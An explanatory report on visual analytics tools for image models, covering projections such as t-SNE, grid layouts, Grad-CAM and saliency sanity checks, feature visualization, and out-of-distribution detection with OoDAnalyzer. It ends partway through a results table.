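# Visual analytics systems for explaining image models: out-of-distribution detection, bias discovery and layer diagnosis

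## What a visual analytics system for image models is

A visual analytics system is an interactive tool that combines automatic computation with linked displays so that a person can form and test explanations. When a user selects an item in one linked display, or linked view, the system highlights the same item in the others. For image models, such a system helps people find out what a neural network has learned from its training images and why it fails on some new ones. The two broad kinds of image model are classifiers, which assign a picture to a category such as "cat" or "dog", and generators, which produce new pictures. Researchers have built visual analytics tools for both, though far more for classifiers.

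### From pixels to class probabilities

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers. A greyscale picture has one number per pixel, usually from 0 to 255, and a colour picture has three per pixel. According to Wang, Liu and Zhang (2023) in *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning*, the main difficulty of learning from such grids is that a model has to respect the spatial arrangement of the numbers and pick out local features. A model that treated the pixels as an unordered list would lose the shapes they form.

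A convolutional neural network (CNN) deals with this using filters. A filter is a small block of weights, often three pixels by three, that slides over the image to detect a pattern. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them, adds up the products and typically replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the filter's activation at that position, which is high where the image matches the pattern. Each filter produces a map of activations, so a layer of 64 filters produces 64 maps. The next layer's filters slide over those maps instead of the pixels, so they can respond to combinations of earlier patterns. Lower layers tend to detect basic shapes and colours, while higher layers tend to detect whole objects.

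Near the end, the network condenses its maps into a single list of activations, called the image's feature vector. The last layer then computes a score for each class, using a different weighted sum of these activations. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total of the results. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and rabbit become probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

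Training starts with random weights, compares the network's outputs with the correct labels, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, over many passes through the data. This procedure favours any pattern that lowers the error on the training images, whether or not a person would consider it relevant.

To compute the feature vector, a vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches, commonly 196 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. It turns each patch into a vector that also encodes the patch's position. Attention layers then update each patch's vector by computing a weight for every patch in the image and blending in their information in proportion to the weights. Attention can combine information from opposite corners of the image in the first layer, while an early CNN filter covers only a small neighbourhood. Attention weights also differ from image to image, whereas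 a CNN's filter weights stay fixed after training.

A transformer with 12 layers, each running 12 attention computations in parallel, produces about 5.5 million attention weights for one picture of 196 patches, which gives tool builders a lot to display. In *State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning*, La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues (2023) found that tools showing which inputs a model relies on use the most complex displays when the model is attention-based.

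### How generators produce images

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives both real training images and generated ones and estimates which are real. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) explains in its glossary that the generator mimics the distribution of the training data to fool the discriminator. After training, the generator works alone and turns each new list of random numbers into a new image.

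A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, a program adds random noise of varying strength to real images, and the model learns to predict the added noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the noise it predicts, and repeats this over many steps. In text-conditioned models such as Stable Diffusion, a written prompt guides every step.

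A generative model can have many acceptable outputs, as Choo and Liu (2018) point out in *Visual Analytics for Explainable Deep Learning*, whereas a photograph of a cat has one correct label. An analyst therefore cannot start with a simple count of right and wrong answers and has to look for patterns across many images. *ASAP* (2026) is a system for identifying and analysing such patterns in AI-generated images.

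### Once round the loop

In visual analytics, the computer performs calculations over thousands of images, and a person judges what the results mean. La Rosa and colleagues describe the work as three connected loops: exploring the data, verifying a hypothesis, and building knowledge from the findings that pass verification.

The numbers in this example are invented, but the scenario comes from Wang and colleagues. Suppose a classifier has learned to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which every cat is black and every dog is white. A developer tests it on 1,000 new photographs, of which 20 show white cats and the rest show black cats or white dogs. The classifier labels all 20 white cats as dogs and gets everything else right.

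1. **Compute.** The system runs all 1,000 photographs through the model and stores the predictions, probabilities and feature vectors.
2. **Display.** It draws each photograph as a point in a projection, which reduces the feature vectors to two dimensions and tries to keep similar items close together.
3. **Select.** The developer notices a knot of errors among the dogs and draws a line around it. A linked view brings up the photographs, and they all show white cats.
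4. **Form a hypothesis.** Perhaps the model relies on coat colour.
5. **Check it.** The developer recolours some of the black cats and runs them through the model again. If the prediction flips to "dog", the hypothesis gains support. If it does not, something else about the 20 photographs may be responsible, such as the background.
6. **Change the data or the model.** The developer adds suitable photographs, retrains, and goes round again to see whether the errors have gone and whether new ones have appeared.

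The accuracy in this example is 98%, but it would be the same if the model had made 20 unrelated mistakes on blurred or unusual pictures, which would be a much less serious fault. Wang and colleagues complain that performance metrics are often too aggregated to give detailed insight. Several tools address this by dividing the errors into slices, which are groups of images that share a property. *VibE* (2025), for instance, helps users analyze a vision model's errors by subgroup.

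A saliency map, a heat map of the image regions that most influenced a prediction, would not settle the matter either. For a white cat, it might well highlight the animal's body, which is also where a reliable classifier should find its evidence. The map would not show whether colour, texture or shape made the difference. La Rosa and colleagues object to heat maps in general because users can see which pixels mattered but must guess why. The loop also lets users compare the image with others and test their guess.

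Many published systems cover only part of the loop. Of the 67 that La Rosa and colleagues examined, 37 let users explore but not change anything, 20 let them edit the input, and 10 let them intervene in the model. Coverage of the final step is also uneven. In *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*, Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (2026) coded 184 papers on visual analytics for machine learning of all kinds. In 60.3% of them, users took concrete actions through the system, such as editing data or tuning a model, though this is weaker evidence than a measured improvement in the model. Another 12.5% described actions outside the system, 12% only envisioned actions, and 15.2% reported none.

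### Bias, spurious correlation and unfamiliar images

The white cats involve three ideas that are easy to run together.

A **spurious correlation** is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but is not part of what the label means. For example, white fur goes with the label "dog" in the training photographs, although dogs need not have white fur.

In this report, a **bias** is a systematic error in a model's behaviour that is tied to a feature of the data, such as a background, a colour or a social group. For example, a classifier might get every white cat wrong.

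An **out-of-distribution (OOD) sample** is a test image of a kind that the training data covered poorly or not at all. Whether an image is OOD depends on the training set. A photograph of a white cat is OOD for this classifier but not for one trained on cats of every colour.

Each can occur without the others. A photograph of a fox is an OOD sample for any cat-and-dog classifier, whether or not the classifier has learned a shortcut. If annotators habitually mislabelled long-haired cats as dogs, a classifier would probably reproduce the mistake, even though the training data contained plenty of long-haired cats. A network may not use a spurious correlation if another feature predicts the labels more easily.

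Often, though, they occur together. Training favours anything that lowers the error, so a network can adopt a spurious correlation as a shortcut. Test images usually come from the same source as the training images and share the correlation, so accuracy stays high and the fault shows only when a test image breaks the link. A search for OOD samples can therefore reveal a bias, and Wang and colleagues use the white cat to explain the purpose of OoDAnalyzer, a tool for finding such samples. Finding one does not identify the cause, however. The model might have failed on the white cat because of its coat or because its breed was unfamiliar.

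People can sometimes catch the problem earlier, in the data. Wang and colleagues report that the developers of DendroMap, a tool for browsing large image collections, noticed that pictures of sunscreen often showed lighter skin. A model could learn to recognise the skin colour instead of the sunscreen.

The distinction also affects the remedy. Adding white cats to the training set would cover the missing kind of image, but every black animal in the set would still be a cat. The developer also needs to add black dogs to break the correlation fully.

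### Origins of the field and how surveys sort it

Visualization of neural networks is older than the current wave of deep learning, and Hohman and colleagues include a system from 2005 among their representative works. They note that researchers often credit Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus with popularizing the approach in computer vision through a 2014 paper that projected a network's learned features back into pixels. Many early visualizations were static pictures, but interactive systems soon followed. La Rosa and colleagues date the start of visual analytics for explaining deep learning to 2015 and 2016, with one paper in each year, and count a peak of 19 papers in 2020.

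Several tools from those years appear often in the literature. CNNVis helps experts understand and diagnose CNNs, DeepEyes monitors a network during training, and ActiVis lets engineers at Facebook compare activations across groups of inputs. DGMTracker helps find the causes of training failures in generative models.

Surveys have since tried to organize the tools. One recent survey, *Visualization of Machine Learning Models through Their Spatial and Temporal Listeners* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), starts from the part of the model that a tool observes.

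| Survey | Works covered | Main way of sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Choo and Liu | A short overview | Purpose: understanding, debugging, or refinement and steering |
| Hohman and colleagues | 38 representative works | Six questions: why, who, what, how, when and where |
| La Rosa and colleagues | 67 systems | Kind of explanation |
| Wang and colleagues | 143 papers, 2016–2022 | Five types of input data and six tasks |
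| Wu and colleagues | 128 papers, 2010–2024 | Part of the model observed, from input data to outputs |
| Xing and colleagues | 184 papers, 2016–2025 | How human knowledge enters the workflow |

The totals differ because the surveys use different inclusion criteria. La Rosa and colleagues include only interactive systems that explain a deep network, and exclude teaching tools and systems that only report performance. Hohman and colleagues include static visualizations, and Wang and colleagues include tools for older methods such as decision trees.

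La Rosa and colleagues sort 67 systems by the users they serve: 27 are for architects, who design new networks, 30 for trainers, who apply existing networks to new problems, and only 10 for end users such as clinicians, who may know little about deep learning. They also distinguish kinds of explanation, which correspond to questions a user might ask: which parts of the input mattered, what the network has learned, which training examples it treats as similar, what would have to change for a different result, and how the model behaves across a whole set of inputs. Most of the systems, 40 of the 67, address the first question.

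Sorting by task shows a gap in the analysis of input data and bias that matters particularly for image models. Among the works on images and similar arrays in the survey by Wang and colleagues, 31 analyse a model's output performance, but only six assess the quality of the input data and five analyse bias. Wu and colleagues found a general preference for outputs, which were displayed in 93.8% of the papers they reviewed, and observed that work on deeper mechanisms had declined in recent years.

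### How the models to be explained have changed

Most early tools were built for CNNs that classify images into a fixed list of classes. La Rosa and colleagues found that CNNs were the most common subject until 2018 and then declined, while transformers appeared in 42% of the papers from 2021.

Since then, image models have changed in training and use as well as architecture. *Explainability for Vision Foundation Models* (Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues, 2025) describes the move from image classifiers such as ResNet to foundation models, which developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. CLIP, for example, represents images and texts as vectors in a shared space. A user can supply candidate labels in words, and the model picks the one whose vector is closest to the image's. Other models generate pictures from text, outline objects or answer questions about a photograph. *A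 Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes recognition without a fixed vocabulary as the prevailing requirement in current applications.

This weakens some of the assumptions behind the older tools. A display with one column per class needs a list of classes, and with CLIP the user types that list. The concept of an OOD sample is also harder to apply when the training set contains hundreds of millions of images that the analyst may not be able to access.

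Foundation models are now also used to explain other models, because a model that connects images with words can help describe what another model has learned. Of the 122 studies that Kazmierczak and colleagues collected, 96 use foundation models to build explainable systems or to explain existing ones, and 26 try to make the foundation models themselves easier to explain.

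## How images and network activity are laid out on a screen

A feature vector often has hundreds or thousands of activations, but a screen has only two dimensions. Most visual analytics systems therefore use some combination of four displays: projections, grids that give each image its own cell, saliency maps, and panels of example pictures that show what a single filter detects. All four discard information, and an analyst who does not know what was lost can mistake an artifact of the display for a fact about the model.

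### Projection with t-SNE

The most common projection method in visual analytics is t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008). It converts the distances between feature vectors into probabilities of selecting one image as another's neighbour. It then arranges points on the page so that their positions yield similar probabilities, without trying to reproduce the original distances.

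Take an image with three companions at distances 1, 2 and 3. t-SNE centres a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve on the image and computes the curve's height at each distance. If the curve has a width of 1, the heights are 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011. Dividing each height by the total gives neighbour probabilities of about 81%, 18% and 1%. In general, the probability that image i picks image j is

pⱼ|ᵢ = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

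where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two feature vectors, σᵢ is the width of the curve around image i, and the sum runs over every image except i.

Each image's curve has its own width. The user chooses the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each image should have, and the program searches for the width that produces it. Curves are therefore narrower in crowded regions than in sparse ones. Formally, perplexity is 2 raised to the entropy of the probabilities in bits. In the example, the perplexity is about 1.7, but typical values run from 5 to 50.

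The program next combines the two directions, since i may pick j more readily than j picks i. For n images, it sets pᵢⱼ = (pⱼ|ᵢ + pᵢ|ⱼ) / 2n, which makes the values for all pairs add up to 1. It then scatters the points at random near the centre of the page and computes a matching set of probabilities, qᵢⱼ, from their positions. On the page, the similarity of two points at distance d is proportional to 1 / (1 + d²). Finally, the program moves the points in small steps to reduce the mismatch

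C = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

Van der Maaten and Hinton compare the process to a set of springs. Each spring pulls two points together if they are too far apart for their similarity, and pushes them apart if they are too close. The formula penalises separating true neighbours heavily but placing dissimilar images side by side only lightly, so the method favours local structure.

The change from a bell curve to 1 / (1 + d²) solves what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be the same distance from one another, but on a flat page only three can. The page therefore has too little room for images that are moderately far apart, and with a bell curve, many weak attractions pull the points together in the middle. The new formula falls off much more slowly, so moderately dissimilar images can be placed far apart and gaps open between the groups.

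Maps made with t-SNE preserve near neighbours well, at least for simple images. Van der Maaten and Hinton mapped 6,000 handwritten digits with a variant of t-SNE that computed similarities using a full set of 60,000. They then labelled each digit by its nearest neighbour. The labels were wrong for 5.13% of the digits when neighbours were chosen by map position, and for 5.75% when they were chosen by all 784 pixel values.

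### Cluster sizes, gaps and outliers

Many other features of a t-SNE map, such as the sizes of clusters, have no reliable meaning. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) ran the method on small artificial data sets whose structure they knew. When one cluster was ten times as spread out as another, the two appeared about the same size on the map. This happens because the adjustable curve widths expand dense regions and contract sparse ones.

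The gaps between clusters were also unreliable. Wattenberg and colleagues made three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. The map showed this spacing correctly at a perplexity of 50, but at lower values the clusters looked evenly spaced. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried showed the spacing correctly. They also plotted 500 points of random noise in 100 dimensions, and at a perplexity of 2 the map seemed to contain distinct clusters.

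*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that careful tuning does not solve the problem. Its main argument needs only the formula for neighbour probabilities. In the example above, the squared distances were 1, 4 and 9. Adding 100 to each makes the distances about 10.05, 10.20 and 10.44, so the farthest companion is now only 4% farther away than the nearest, rather than three times as far. Yet the extra 100 multiplies every height on the bell curve by the same factor, which cancels in the division. The probabilities are still 81%, 18% and 1%, so t-SNE draws the same map.

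Any clustered t-SNE map could therefore have come from data with almost no separation between the clusters. Bergam and colleagues demonstrated this with measurements of 2,638 cells from a genetics data set, building an "impostor" version that had far weaker clusters but produced a nearly indistinguishable map. The impostor kept the order of the distances, so each cell still had the same nearest neighbours. A cluster of white cats on a map is thus some evidence that the network places those images closer to one another than to the rest, but it doesn't show how much closer.

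The results on outliers matter more for finding OOD samples. Even when a point is far from everything else in feature space, its neighbour probabilities add up to 1, because the formula divides by their total. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose the combined probabilities partly to give every point a definite place on the map. As a result, t-SNE ties even an extreme outlier to some of the other points. Bergam and colleagues proved that, in a large data set, the gap around a lone outlier on a finished map cannot exceed about 3.3 times the width of everything else, however extreme the outlier was originally. In practice the ratio seldom passed 0.2. They also mapped 5,050 financial records, of which 50 were fraudulent and registered as outliers in the original data. t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the rest. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that projects data onto the directions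 in which they vary most, kept most of the frauds apart.

This conflicts with some current advice. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (2026), Jeon, Park and colleagues rate t-SNE as well suited to identifying outliers, largely because participants in a user study by Xia and colleagues did that task best with t-SNE and UMAP. UMAP is a newer projection method that links each item to its nearest neighbours in a graph, then looks for a flat layout with a similar graph. Both findings can be true, since people may be good at spotting the stray points a map shows even though it fails to show others. The image behind a stray point is worth inspecting, but the absence of stray points is weak evidence that the test set contains no unfamiliar images. A safer design computes an OOD score from the original features and uses the map only for context.

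### How analysts use projections, and newer viewers

Tool builders often ignore these limits. Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 visual analytics papers that used projections and found t-SNE in 75 and UMAP in 31. When the task was finding neighbours or clusters, the method was usually suitable. But researchers often used t-SNE or UMAP to compare distances or densities, which neither method preserves well. Jeon and colleagues recommend PCA for those tasks, or multidimensional scaling, which tries to match the original distances directly. About 44% of the papers gave no reason for the choice of method. Three of the 12 practitioners interviewed for the review said they used UMAP because they feared reviewers would criticise an alternative. The judgements of misuse are coarse because they are based on the choice of method, and few papers reported settings such as perplexity. However, *A Critical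 Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) also found frequent mismatches between method and task in other fields.

The same review reports an objection to the very common practice of selecting images by drawing a loop around a region of the map, as the developer did in the white-cat example. Because the map is distorted, the loop may include images that are not similar in feature space and leave out some that are. Visualization researchers have proposed selection tools that correct the distortion locally. A simpler precaution is to list each selected image's nearest neighbours in the original feature space and check whether they fall inside the loop.

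Large data sets are easier to map than they used to be. Van der Maaten and Hinton considered standard t-SNE impractical for much more than 10,000 points. *Embedding Atlas* (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source viewer from Apple that draws 4 million points at 60 frames a second on a laptop chip, and more than 10 million at 25. The viewer can compute feature vectors for images or text, project them with UMAP, and link the map to charts of the data set's other fields. An analyst could, for example, click on one camera model in a bar chart and see where its photographs fall on the map. The viewer can also find items similar to a selected point and label clusters automatically.

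Those clusters need the same caution as the map, because the program finds them from the density of points on the page, and UMAP does not preserve density faithfully. Ren and colleagues compared the viewer's features with those of five others and measured its drawing speed. Their results show that the viewer is fast and convenient, but they left a user study for later, so whether people draw better conclusions with it is still untested.

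Some designers add a second display that does not depend on the projection. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, place a graph beside a UMAP map. Each node represents a small neighbourhood in the original space, and a line joins two nodes that share members. They built the graph for features of a language model. In one case, it grouped two true nearest neighbours whose closeness UMAP had distorted.

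### Giving every image its own cell

Showing images as points saves space, but an analyst has to see the images themselves to learn what a cluster has in common. Images drawn at their projected positions overlap, so a grid layout moves each one to its own cell, as close as possible to its projected position.

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *OoDAnalyzer*, use such a grid to show suspected OOD samples among ordinary images. They project the images with t-SNE, lay a grid over the result, and treat the rest as an assignment problem. Let wᵢⱼ be the distance from the projected position of image i to the centre of cell j, and let δᵢⱼ be 1 if image i goes into cell j and 0 otherwise. The program minimises

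Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ δᵢⱼ

subject to two conditions: each image gets exactly one cell, and each cell gets exactly one image. If there are more cells than images, blank dummy images fill the remainder.

A one-dimensional example shows why the program has to consider all the images together. Suppose three images have projected positions 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and the cells are centred at 0.17, 0.50 and 0.83. A program that always made the closest match first would put the image at 0.2 in the first cell, only 0.03 away. The image at 0.1 would then move 0.40 to the middle cell and the image at 0.9 would move 0.07 to the last one, for a total of 0.50. Keeping the images in their original order gives a total of 0.07 + 0.30 + 0.07 = 0.44, the smallest possible.

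Exact algorithms for this problem exist, but the standard one that Chen and colleagues used as their baseline takes time proportional to the cube of the number of images in the worst case. That is too slow for a display that has to rearrange itself each time the user zooms in.

Most images end up near their projected positions, so the program saves time by considering only the k nearest cells for each image. This reduces the worst-case time from N³ to kN² for N images. However, a small k can make it impossible to give every image its own cell. In the example with k = 1, the images at 0.1 and 0.2 both have the first cell as their only candidate, and no image has the middle cell as a candidate.

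By Hall's theorem, a result about matching two sets, a full assignment exists if and only if every group of images has, between them, at least as many candidate cells as there are images in the group. Here two images have only one candidate cell between them, so no full assignment exists. Chen and colleagues avoid checking every group by adjusting the list of candidates until each image has exactly k candidate cells and each cell is a candidate for exactly k images. This guarantees a full assignment because any group of m images then has mk links to cells, and each cell has at most k of those links, so the group has at least m candidate cells.

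To repair the links, the program goes through the cells that are candidates for too many images, starting with the most crowded. For each one, it removes the longest link it can replace and links that image to the nearest cell that has too few links. In the example at k = 1, it replaces the link from 0.1 to the first cell with a link from 0.1 to the middle cell. This makes a full assignment possible, but it is the one with a total of 0.50. At k = 2, the best assignment is still available after the repair, and the solver finds it, with a total of 0.44. A larger k takes more time but reduces the risk that the program will remove a link that the best layout needs.

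On real data, the approximation increases the total distance only slightly. Chen and colleagues took 2,025 images from each of five data sets and arranged them in 45 by 45 grids. The exact method took between 2.90 and 4.90 seconds, depending on the data set. With k = 100, the assignment took about 0.6 seconds and the total distance was less than 0.1% above the optimum. Even with k = 50, it was less than 0.4% above. These timings exclude t-SNE, so users wait longer when the system also has to compute a new projection.

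A low total distance means that the grid follows the t-SNE map closely, including the map's errors. The grid also removes the little information the map gave about separation, because it spaces the images evenly. An unfamiliar image therefore looks as close to its neighbours as an ordinary one does. To compensate, OoDAnalyzer uses darker shades for images that its detector gives higher OOD scores.

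A grid also fills up quickly, so for larger collections OoDAnalyzer shows a sample and reveals more images as the user zooms in. It samples more heavily from sparse regions and suspected OOD images, which makes these images easier to find but also makes them look more common than they are.

### Saliency maps and Grad-CAM

After an analyst selects a misclassified image, the next display is usually a saliency map. OoDAnalyzer uses Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). The method explains a trained CNN's score for a class, such as "cat", without changing the network.

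1. **Run the image through the network.** The program stores the activation maps A₁, A₂ and so on from the last convolutional layer, along with the class score y before softmax.
2. **Compute gradients.** For every position in every map, it calculates ∂y/∂A, the rate at which the cat score would change if the activation there rose slightly.
3. **Average them.** The mean gradient over all Z positions in map k becomes that map's weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ.
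4. **Combine the maps.** The program multiplies each activation map by its weight, adds up the results position by position, and replaces negative totals with zero: L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ).
5. **Enlarge the result.** It stretches L to the size of the photograph and overlays it as a heat map.

Suppose a layer has only two maps, each with four positions. One responds to ears, with activations 3, 0, 0 and 0 and a weight of 0.5. The other responds to grass, with activations 0, 0, 2 and 2 and a weight of −0.4. The weighted sums are 1.5, 0, −0.8 and −0.8. Step 4 sets the negative sums to zero, so only the ear remains. Selvaraju and colleagues included this step because negative values probably belong to other classes, and found that the resulting maps located objects less accurately without it.

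Using the last convolutional layer is a compromise. Its filters respond to parts of objects, and its maps still show where those parts are, but the maps are small. In VGG, a widely used CNN, they measure 14 by 14, so each value covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. Such a map can separate a cat from a dog in the same photograph, but it is too coarse to pick out the cat's whiskers.

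To show that the maps are useful, Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the brightest region of each map and compared it with boxes people had drawn around the object. Grad-CAM's error rate on VGG was 56.5%, against 61.1% for maps made from plain pixel gradients. This test measures whether a map covers the object, not whether it shows what the network used. If a classifier recognised cows by the grass around them, an accurate map would highlight the grass and score badly.

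### Randomisation tests for saliency maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a more direct test. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that explains what a trained network has learned should change when the weights are randomised. They randomised a trained network's weights layer by layer, from the output down to the input, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network until it had memorised shuffled labels, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

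The outcomes of the first test differed sharply between methods.

| Method | How it makes the map | Result with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how fast the class score changes with each pixel | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Adds up weighted activation maps | Passed, with one discrepant measure |
| Guided backpropagation | Computes the gradient but drops negative values on the way back through the network | Failed |
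| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies the two preceding maps | Failed |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the gradient by the pixel values | Mixed |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients between a neutral image and the real one | Mixed |

Guided backpropagation gave almost the same picture whether or not the network had learned anything. Adebayo and colleagues point out that its maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network. The two mixed cases are more misleading. Randomising the weights scrambled which pixels counted for the class and which counted against it, but the shape of the animal stayed visible, so a person could easily take the picture for a sensible explanation.

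Grad-CAM passed the test, and Adebayo and colleagues saw its maps change as they randomised the network. But on one of their numerical measures, which compares the visual structure of two pictures, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the guided methods that failed.

A later paper, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), found that whether a method passes the checks depends on the task. It used artificial images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. In one task, a network had to name either the digit or the shape in the image. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the correct object and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. A plausible explanation is that the original test is hard to pass because, in a photograph of a single object, an accurate map looks much like a tracing of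 the outlines. The result shows that guided backpropagation does not always ignore the model, but it does not show that its maps are reliable on ordinary photographs, where nobody knows what the correct map is.

An analyst should therefore run the randomisation test on their own network and images before relying on a method. Failure is a good reason to distrust the method's maps, but a pass shows only that the maps depend on the trained weights. The test does not show whether saliency maps help people make better judgements, which researchers have studied in user experiments.

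### Showing what a filter detects

A saliency map concerns one image. The simplest way to find out what a filter responds to in general is to search a large set of images for the patches that activate it most. The program runs the images through the network, records the filter's activation at every position, and keeps the highest values. For each one, it cuts out the receptive field, which is the part of the image that could have influenced the activation. The receptive field grows with depth. With filters three pixels wide, it measures 3 by 3 pixels in the first layer, 5 by 5 in the second and 7 by 7 in the third, and it grows faster if the network shrinks its maps between layers. The patches form a small gallery. DeepEyes, the tool for monitoring training, arranges such patches in a projection called the Input Map.

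Patches have the advantage of being real images, but as with the white cats, the analyst still has to work out which shared feature matters. If all nine patches show a brown ear against grass, the filter may detect ears, brown fur or the boundary between brown and green. The gallery also shows only the strongest responses, so a filter that reacts strongly to ears and moderately to a hundred other things can have the same top nine patches as one that reacts to ears alone.

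Feature visualization generates an image to help isolate what activates a filter. The program starts with random noise, computes how each pixel affects the filter's activation, adjusts the pixels to increase it, then repeats the last two steps. Additional constraints prevent high-frequency speckle. The image often contains recognisable fragments such as eyes, feathers or fabric, without the incidental background of a photograph.

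Interpreting these pictures relies on the assumption that the network processes a synthesised image much as it processes a photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Don't trust your eyes*, using Inception-V1, an ordinary image classifier. They synthesised images for each output unit, which stands for a known class, and fed the images back into the network. In every layer, they measured how closely the activations matched those from photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 was the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 was the similarity between photographs of different classes.

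In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity was close to 0, meaning that a synthesised cat resembled real cats in its activations about as little as a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza does. Similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since a synthetic picture need not share the fine texture of a photograph. But the mismatch extended into layers that other researchers have described as responding to parts of objects, and analysts would hope to learn from those layers. The experiment examined output units in one network, so it does not establish that pictures of filters in the middle layers are equally misleading.

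Geirhos and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for caution. Feature visualization searches for the input that produces the highest activation, but a function's peak gives little information about its other values. Two filters could both reach their maximum of 1 on the same synthetic image and their minimum of 0 on another, and so have identical visualizations, yet one could respond to a white cat with 0.9 and the other with 0.1. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing the two extreme images and their values does not guarantee a correct guess even about whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. A guarantee requires strong prior knowledge about the function, for instance that its output changes only slowly as the image changes. The visualizations may still be informative for some networks.

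A developer can also make feature visualizations misleading on purpose. Geirhos and colleagues altered networks so that their visualizations showed arbitrary pictures while their behaviour on photographs stayed almost the same. An outside auditor therefore cannot rely on feature visualization alone if the developer has something to hide. For ordinary debugging, Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the pictures to suggest hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always viewing them alongside samples from the data set. To test a suspected ear filter, the analyst could cover the ears in a set of photographs and measure whether the activation falls. Top-activating patches help the analyst choose the photographs, but other researchers have shown how to manipulate a network so that these patches mislead too.

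## Finding test images that the training data did not cover

Chen and colleagues built OoDAnalyzer after helping a machine learning expert with a classifier that failed on white dogs and black cats. Its training set contained only light-coloured cats and dark-coloured dogs, the reverse of the earlier white-cat example. The team could not explain the failures for several weeks, until they compared the training and test images side by side. OoDAnalyzer was designed to make such comparisons quicker. It takes a training set, a test set and a trained classifier, and gives each test image an OOD score. It then shows the suspicious images among ordinary ones so that a person can work out what the training set lacks.

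*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) describes two broad kinds of unfamiliar images, those produced by covariate shift and those produced by semantic shift. Under covariate shift, the images look different but the old labels still apply, as when a model trained on dogs in front of grass is shown a dog in a raincoat. More pictures of dogs may fix this. Under semantic shift, the old labels no longer fit, as when a cat-and-dog classifier is shown a fox. The classifier then needs a new class or a way to return no label.

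### Scoring images by disagreement

OoDAnalyzer's detector extends deep ensembles, a method that trains several copies of one neural network from different random starting weights. The copies tend to agree on images like the training data and to disagree on others. Chen and colleagues wanted more variety than random starting weights provide, so they also varied the description of the image.

1. **Describe each image in ten ways.** Six descriptions are feature vectors from neural networks. The other four use older, hand-designed methods: SIFT, ORB and BRIEF, which record local patterns of light and dark, and superpixels, which group similar neighbouring pixels.
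2. **Train three classifiers on each description.** All are logistic regressions, simple models that turn a weighted sum of features into class probabilities. They differ in a setting that controls how strongly training holds the weights near zero. Ten descriptions times three settings gives 30 classifiers.
3. **Average the predictions.** For each class c, the program takes the mean p̄(c) of the 30 probabilities.
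4. **Compute the entropy of the average.** The OOD score is H = −Σ p̄(c) log p̄(c), summed over the classes. It is zero when the average puts everything on one class and highest when it is spread evenly.

For example, two classifiers might each assign probabilities to cat and dog. If one gives (0.99, 0.01) and the other gives (0.01, 0.99), the average is (0.5, 0.5) and its entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two classes. If both give (0.99, 0.01), the entropy of the average is only 0.08 bits.

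Two classifiers that both predict (0.5, 0.5) also produce a score of 1 bit, although they agree. Because OoDAnalyzer uses total entropy, a high score can mean either confident disagreement or shared uncertainty, and a blurred photograph of an ordinary cat may score as high as an animal missing from the training data. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions would separate the two cases, leaving 0.92 bits for the disagreement and zero for the shared uncertainty.

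The method fails when all the classifiers rely on the same wrong cue. For example, if all 30 have learned that light fur means "cat", each might give a white dog a 0.99 probability of being a cat. The score would then be 0.08 bits, the same as for an ordinary white cat. Adding more classifiers of the same kind does not help. The hand-designed descriptions partly help, because a classifier that receives only local patterns of light and dark cannot easily determine the colour of the coat.

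Chen and colleagues tested the detector on three data sets where they knew which images were unfamiliar. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Training images | Unfamiliar test images | Deep ensembles | 10 classifiers | 30 classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
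| Dark dogs and light cats | Light dogs and dark cats | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
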